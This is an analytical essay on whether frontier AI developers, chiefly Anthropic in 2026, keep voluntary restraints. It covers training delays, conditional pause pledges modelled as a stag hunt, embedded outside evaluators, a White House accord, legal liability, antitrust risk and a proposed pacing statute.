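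The motive is plausible, but it fits some cases better than others. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei published his essay when Democrats were about to take control of Congress. A voluntary delay might have made his proposals more persuasive. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the midterm elections, so it chose to delay without knowing the result.

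When Anthropic withheld Mythos, the administration opposed most new regulation. Refusing the Pentagon's terms also antagonised the government, whose help Anthropic would have needed to burden its rivals with regulation. OpenAI had little such advantage to gain from halting its own model. The summer pauses may have strengthened the case for regulation, but the companies had a more immediate reason to stop.

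A company seeking an advantage should support rules only while they hurt its rivals more than itself, so its private lobbying would be the best evidence of its motives. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill leaked in October, which Anthropic had promoted in Congress, would have set a high bar for halting a model and overridden some state rules. Six weeks later Amodei argued that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, since one of its policy staff had promised to revise the draft within days. If it goes back to supporting weaker rules in private, sincere concern will be a less convincing explanation of its public proposals.

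### Sincere commitment

The best evidence of sincerity is restraint that hurts a company, brings it little praise and does not otherwise protect it. Anthropic's silence about Mythos in February and March comes closest to meeting this standard, if the model was ready to sell. The refusal to the Pentagon is also good evidence because it was expensive enough to matter and created a powerful opponent.

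Anthropic's wider record is mixed. The blogger Mowshowitz says the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure can force its decisions in ways that are hard to see. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. That share has no natural benchmark, and safety research may need less computing power than training does, but the figure suggests that safety was far from the company's main use of its resources.

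In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus describes slowing frontier AI development as a task for the whole industry and self-improving AI as central to the business. Investors who believed this would not expect the company to keep accepting large delays alone. Amodei had taken a similar position in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he committed Anthropic unilaterally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but said that a slower pace would require coordination.

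These motives can also coincide. A chief executive may sincerely fear misuse, want credit for preventing it and hope that rivals will have to follow. So far, developers who were sincerely concerned would also have had reputational and legal reasons for most of the same restraint, so there is little evidence from these cases of how much restraint they would show out of sincere concern alone, even when their other motives favored release.

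### How hard it was to wait

None of these decisions put a company's survival at risk. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, and the share sale later raised $81 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter.

A pessimistic assumption is that postponing pretraining delayed all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks. At 45 percent growth a quarter, revenue would then be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. In a quarter with the same revenue as the third, the loss would be about $2.6 billion, or 2 percent of the June reserves. The loss would recur in later quarters, but Anthropic could absorb it for a long time.

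The delay matters more relative to competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of Anthropic's work had sped up that much, stopping all of it for six weeks would lose as much progress as a twelve-week stop the year before. Anthropic stopped only one part of its work, so its loss should be smaller.

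In 2026, too, a developer fell behind and survived. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for part of the third quarter. Its growth slowed sharply, but it remained profitable by his preferred measures, and he thought Opus 5.5 had put it back in front by late October. This is direct evidence against the argument that a developer must match every advance to survive.

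Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, so there was no sign in the share price that the announcement endangered the company. The rise does not show that investors thought the delay was harmless, because they had known since October about a delay of more than a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day as the company joined MSCI's global indexes.

A much longer pause could put Anthropic in financial danger. It has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. If it released no new models for a year, most of its revenue would come from products that customers now replace within months. The 2026 cases show that a rich developer can afford to wait for weeks, or about four months in the case of Mythos. They don't show what a poorer company would do, or what Anthropic would do if it didn't know when a pause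 would end.

These cases fit the strict vital-interest condition, which predicts restraint whenever survival is not threatened. They are harder to explain for realists who think that competition makes companies seize every advantage, though those realists could reply that the companies would soon recover most of what they gave up.

### Promises made before the pressure

A pause after an accident is weak evidence of whether a developer keeps its promises. Suppose that continuing to train is worth 50 more to a company than pausing, so it would pause only if it gave its promise a weight of at least 50. If an accident then lowers the expected value of continuing by 60, the company will pause even if it gives its promise no weight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead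 of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution that did not follow any accident at Anthropic. He did not say that any promise required it, and in February the company had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so it could have started in November without breaking its word. The decision is evidence that a developer may restrain itself voluntarily, but it does not show whether a pledge would have held if the delay had become much more expensive.

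Anthropic's restrictions on military use are different because they were in place before the Pentagon demanded their removal. The company kept them despite a specific threat and suffered consequences for doing so. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer keeping a commitment under pressure, though it did not slow the company's research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. He made this promise in advance, and keeping it could ruin the company. But the promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and he does not say what evidence would change their minds, so they could continue through almost any danger without clearly breaking it.

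Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company may use the model for safety and security research during that time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental and intended as a small step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance.

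If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its capabilities researchers would have to rely on the previous one for about 12 percent of the time. The wait would slow them more if the new model was much better at research, and the effect would grow as AI took over more of the work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a record. Because the wait is an experiment, the company could end it without breaking a lasting promise. The wait would face a harder test if a rival released a stronger model during those two weeks and outside evaluators could confirm that Anthropic still waited.

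## Conditional pledges, monitoring and legal backing

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone. A developer that fears being overtaken could instead promise to wait only as long as its rivals do. This conditional pledge commits the developer to less than an absolute one, but it may last longer because the developer has less reason to break it.

### Why a condition can make a pledge last

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. Both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, so this is a stag hunt.

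A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pausing is worthwhile when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two thirds.

Now suppose the developer can monitor its rival and resume work as soon as it sees the rival racing. It still loses some ground, but pausing alone now brings 1.5 instead of 0. Its expected payoff from pausing is 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), so the necessary probability falls to one third.

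If the rival is equally likely to pause or race, a developer that keeps an absolute pledge has an expected payoff of 2, one that races has 2.5, and one that keeps a conditional pledge has 2.75. A self-interested developer would therefore break the absolute pledge and keep the conditional one, although both require the same conduct as long as the rival pauses.

Poor monitoring removes much of this advantage. In the last row of the table, a false alarm is assumed to turn a joint pause into a race worth 2 to each side.

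| Monitoring | Necessary probability that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Catches every violation, with no false alarms | 33% |
| Catches half of violations, with no false alarms | 56% |
| Catches every violation, with a 25% chance of a false alarm | 50% |

If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer would race no matter how likely its rival was to pause. But the rival may be monitoring too. If its quick response cut that payoff to 3.5, pausing would again be worthwhile at a one-half probability that the rival pauses.

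If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their word while racing, so one has to go first or some event has to start the pause for both. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed using a failed test for dangerous capabilities as that event. The developer whose model failed would pause related work and notify the others, which would pause too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal requirement.

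### Anthropic's three conditional pledges

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and added three pledges that depend on competitors. They appear in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
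| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost or effort | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

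The first pledge applies when waiting is least damaging to Anthropic, since a company with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. The pledge lapses as the lead disappears. To know that the pledge applies, Anthropic needs clear evidence about models that its competitors may not have announced.

The second pledge is closest to the one in the example, but it requires much more confidence in rivals. In the example, good monitoring made a pause worthwhile when the rival had a one in three chance of pausing. Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it is released from the duty if even one is careless or keeps its precautions secret. If each of four relevant competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the pledge would have only a 41 percent chance of binding Anthropic.

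Neither of these pledges applies when Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, so Anthropic has no duty to delay when competitive pressure is strongest.

Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in. It admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, and the outside review it commissions about once a year covers procedure rather than outcomes. Even an honest officer could easily misjudge a competitor's secret work. An officer who wanted to avoid a delay would have a reason to think the worst of competitors, because the first pledge lapses if they seem fast and the second lapses if even one of them seems careless.

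All three pledges survive in the same words in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

However, the first two pledges depend on the definition of a highly capable model, which has changed. In February, Anthropic meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold was either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools, however much they contributed, only kept the overall pace steady while other factors were slowing progress.

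This definition may soon matter. The doubling in speed that METR estimated this autumn doesn't meet it by itself, because Anthropic measures progress across all capabilities and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. But the figures are close enough that whether the definition is met could depend on who measures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

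Anthropic can't apply its pledges reliably unless it knows what its competitors are doing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, Amodei writes in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

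An evaluator inside one company helps its competitors only if the findings reach them quickly. Companies will not want to reveal trade secrets, but they may not have to. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports are allowed to publish their concerns about the company as long as they keep details such as a model's architecture confidential. Under similar terms, an evaluator could confirm, without revealing anything about the model, that a training run had not started.

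Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that Amodei's moral concerns can be reconciled with Anthropic's interests, and notes that the company did not postpone its share sale. If the developers are in a stag hunt, evaluators may not need the backing of penalties. But if Karpf is right about the companies' interests, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reporting a violation changes little unless someone punishes the violator or rivals respond quickly.

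### Shared thresholds

Evaluators also need to know what would count as a violation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared capability thresholds. If all developers agreed to strengthen their safeguards or stop at the same level of capability, evaluators at different companies could check for the same thing, and a developer would find it harder to claim that its model was just below the threshold.

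Choosing the thresholds is difficult. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and admitted that it was hard to define in practice. A company that sets its own threshold can at least correct a mistake quickly, whereas developers that share one would have to agree on each correction, and those closest to the threshold would have the most to gain from raising it.

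### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* explains, each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, set up a team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

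The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Reuters reports that each is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is weaker, as each company "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to tell how thorough the auditor is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without either learning whether the other was as careful.

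The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories promised the controls whether or not the law requires them. They could make this promise without conditions because they give up little by keeping it, and most were already doing some of what it covers. The accord could still support a later pledge about pace, since the auditors who check a company's controls might also be able to check whether it had paused development.

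### Liability for false statements

A company that publishes a safety claim takes on some legal risk even if nobody can enforce the pledge behind it. American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers and makes them liable for materially false or misleading statements to investors. If a developer falsely announced that it had paused training, customers or regulators might show that the claim affected what people bought, and investors might show that it affected the company's share price.

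The law is much less useful against a company that changes its mind, because a developer that sincerely promises to pause and later openly withdraws the promise has generally not made a false statement. Liability for false statements therefore supports conditional pledges mainly by making claims about present facts more believable, such as a company's claim that it is still pausing. It also gives lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with statements of aims and intentions, which are harder to prove false.

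Relying on investors for enforcement is awkward because a pause may cost them money. They want to know what a company is doing but may not want it to be careful.

Liability for the harm their models cause gives developers a more direct reason for caution. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take robust liability and regulation, as well as a change in the race itself. In his November essay, Amodei accepted that a company should be liable for damage caused by its negligence even if it obeyed AI regulations, according to Mynavi News. But a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so liability deters large disasters less than small ones.

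### When rivals agree to slow down

A joint pause could be illegal under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports Amodei's view that developers need a waiver, since a court could otherwise treat a collective slowdown as collusion. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company may adopt a safety practice alone without breaking the law, but agreeing with competitors on pace is much riskier.

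A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord might work in practice as an antitrust waiver, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. That protection would be fragile, because private parties can sue under the antitrust laws and a voluntary accord does not change those laws.

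Conditional pledges fall between these two cases. A company that announces on its own what it will do if its competitors are careful has not made an agreement with them. But if several companies publish matching conditions and then slow down together, a plaintiff could argue that they have tacitly agreed to do so. The single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would reduce this risk a little, because the developers would have less need to talk to one another. A law would reduce it much more, because each company would slow down to obey the law rather than to keep a bargain with its rivals.

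### Amodei's proposed statute

In November Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give embedded evaluators access. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could also stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he didn't specify these thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

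He would also require a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying out, but it would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend it. If a company trained a much more capable model every four months, its capabilities researchers would have to rely on the previous model for half to three quarters of the time.

Unlike monitoring alone, a fine can remove the need for developers to trust each other. Suppose that in the earlier example the government fines a developer *c* for racing. Without monitoring by its rival, a developer that pauses alone still gets 0, while two that race get 2 − *c* each. Once *c* exceeds 2, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If monitoring raises the payoff from pausing alone to 1.5, a fine above 0.5 is enough. If the government catches only half of all violations, the fines would have to be twice as large.

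Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. Its six-week delay in pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, by his estimate.

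These are median estimates from the group's own model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could avoid some waits by improving its models in many small steps.

### Whether a law would protect the leaders

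David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, objected in September that laboratories wanting to slow down don't need anyone's approval. He sees their calls for government intervention as requests for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, similarly asked whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for everyone.

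Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from pausing alone. In the example, however, a company that does so gets 0, even though it would prefer a joint pause to a race. Employees of frontier developers described the same problem in an open letter they signed in the summer, writing that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A sincere company in this position would be expected to ask for a common rule, but so would one that wants to burden its competitors, so the request itself is poor evidence of motive.

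A waiting period in the law would most disadvantage whichever company had just trained the best model, and it would give the others time to catch up. Audits and risk assessments do more to protect the leaders. Exempting smaller developers would help them only until they approached the frontier. Gomez's objection applies more strongly to the accord, whose signatories meet to set their own standards, than to Amodei's statute, under which an agency would set the thresholds.

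Other critics think the statute is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Self-help between states

An American law that punished racing would largely end self-help among American developers in the matters it covered, because each could rely on the government to restrain the others. A realist would point out that the government still has no authority above it. If it believed that China was about to overtake the United States, it could suspend the law's waiting period or refuse to enforce it. Whether developers continued to hold back would then depend on how much danger the government thought it was in.

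Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. There were some grounds for this suspicion, since Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

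Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much can be done without China. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also thinks that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up little strategic advantage. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would probably take many years, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. Both claims can be true. A country with a six-month lead would still be ahead after the two-month delay that Lifland expects from the waiting period, but it would lose its lead in a delay of several years unless its rival slowed down too. How much can be done without China therefore depends on how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

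Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This conditional pledge between states solves the problem of who goes first by having the United States accept some risk at the start. That risk is smaller if the United States can tell quickly whether China is racing.

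Governments would find it harder to monitor a mutual slowdown than companies under a single law would, because China and the United States would each have to admit foreign evaluators to their laboratories. Amodei therefore thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects joint standards for testing models before release to be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself to be harder still. So far the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither government could use it to verify that the other had slowed down.

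Congress could also make the American law conditional, for example by letting the agency shorten the waiting period if a foreign developer came close to overtaking American ones. The government would then have less reason to abandon the law. But like Anthropic under its own policy, it would have to judge how close its rivals were from incomplete information, and it would have an interest in the answer.
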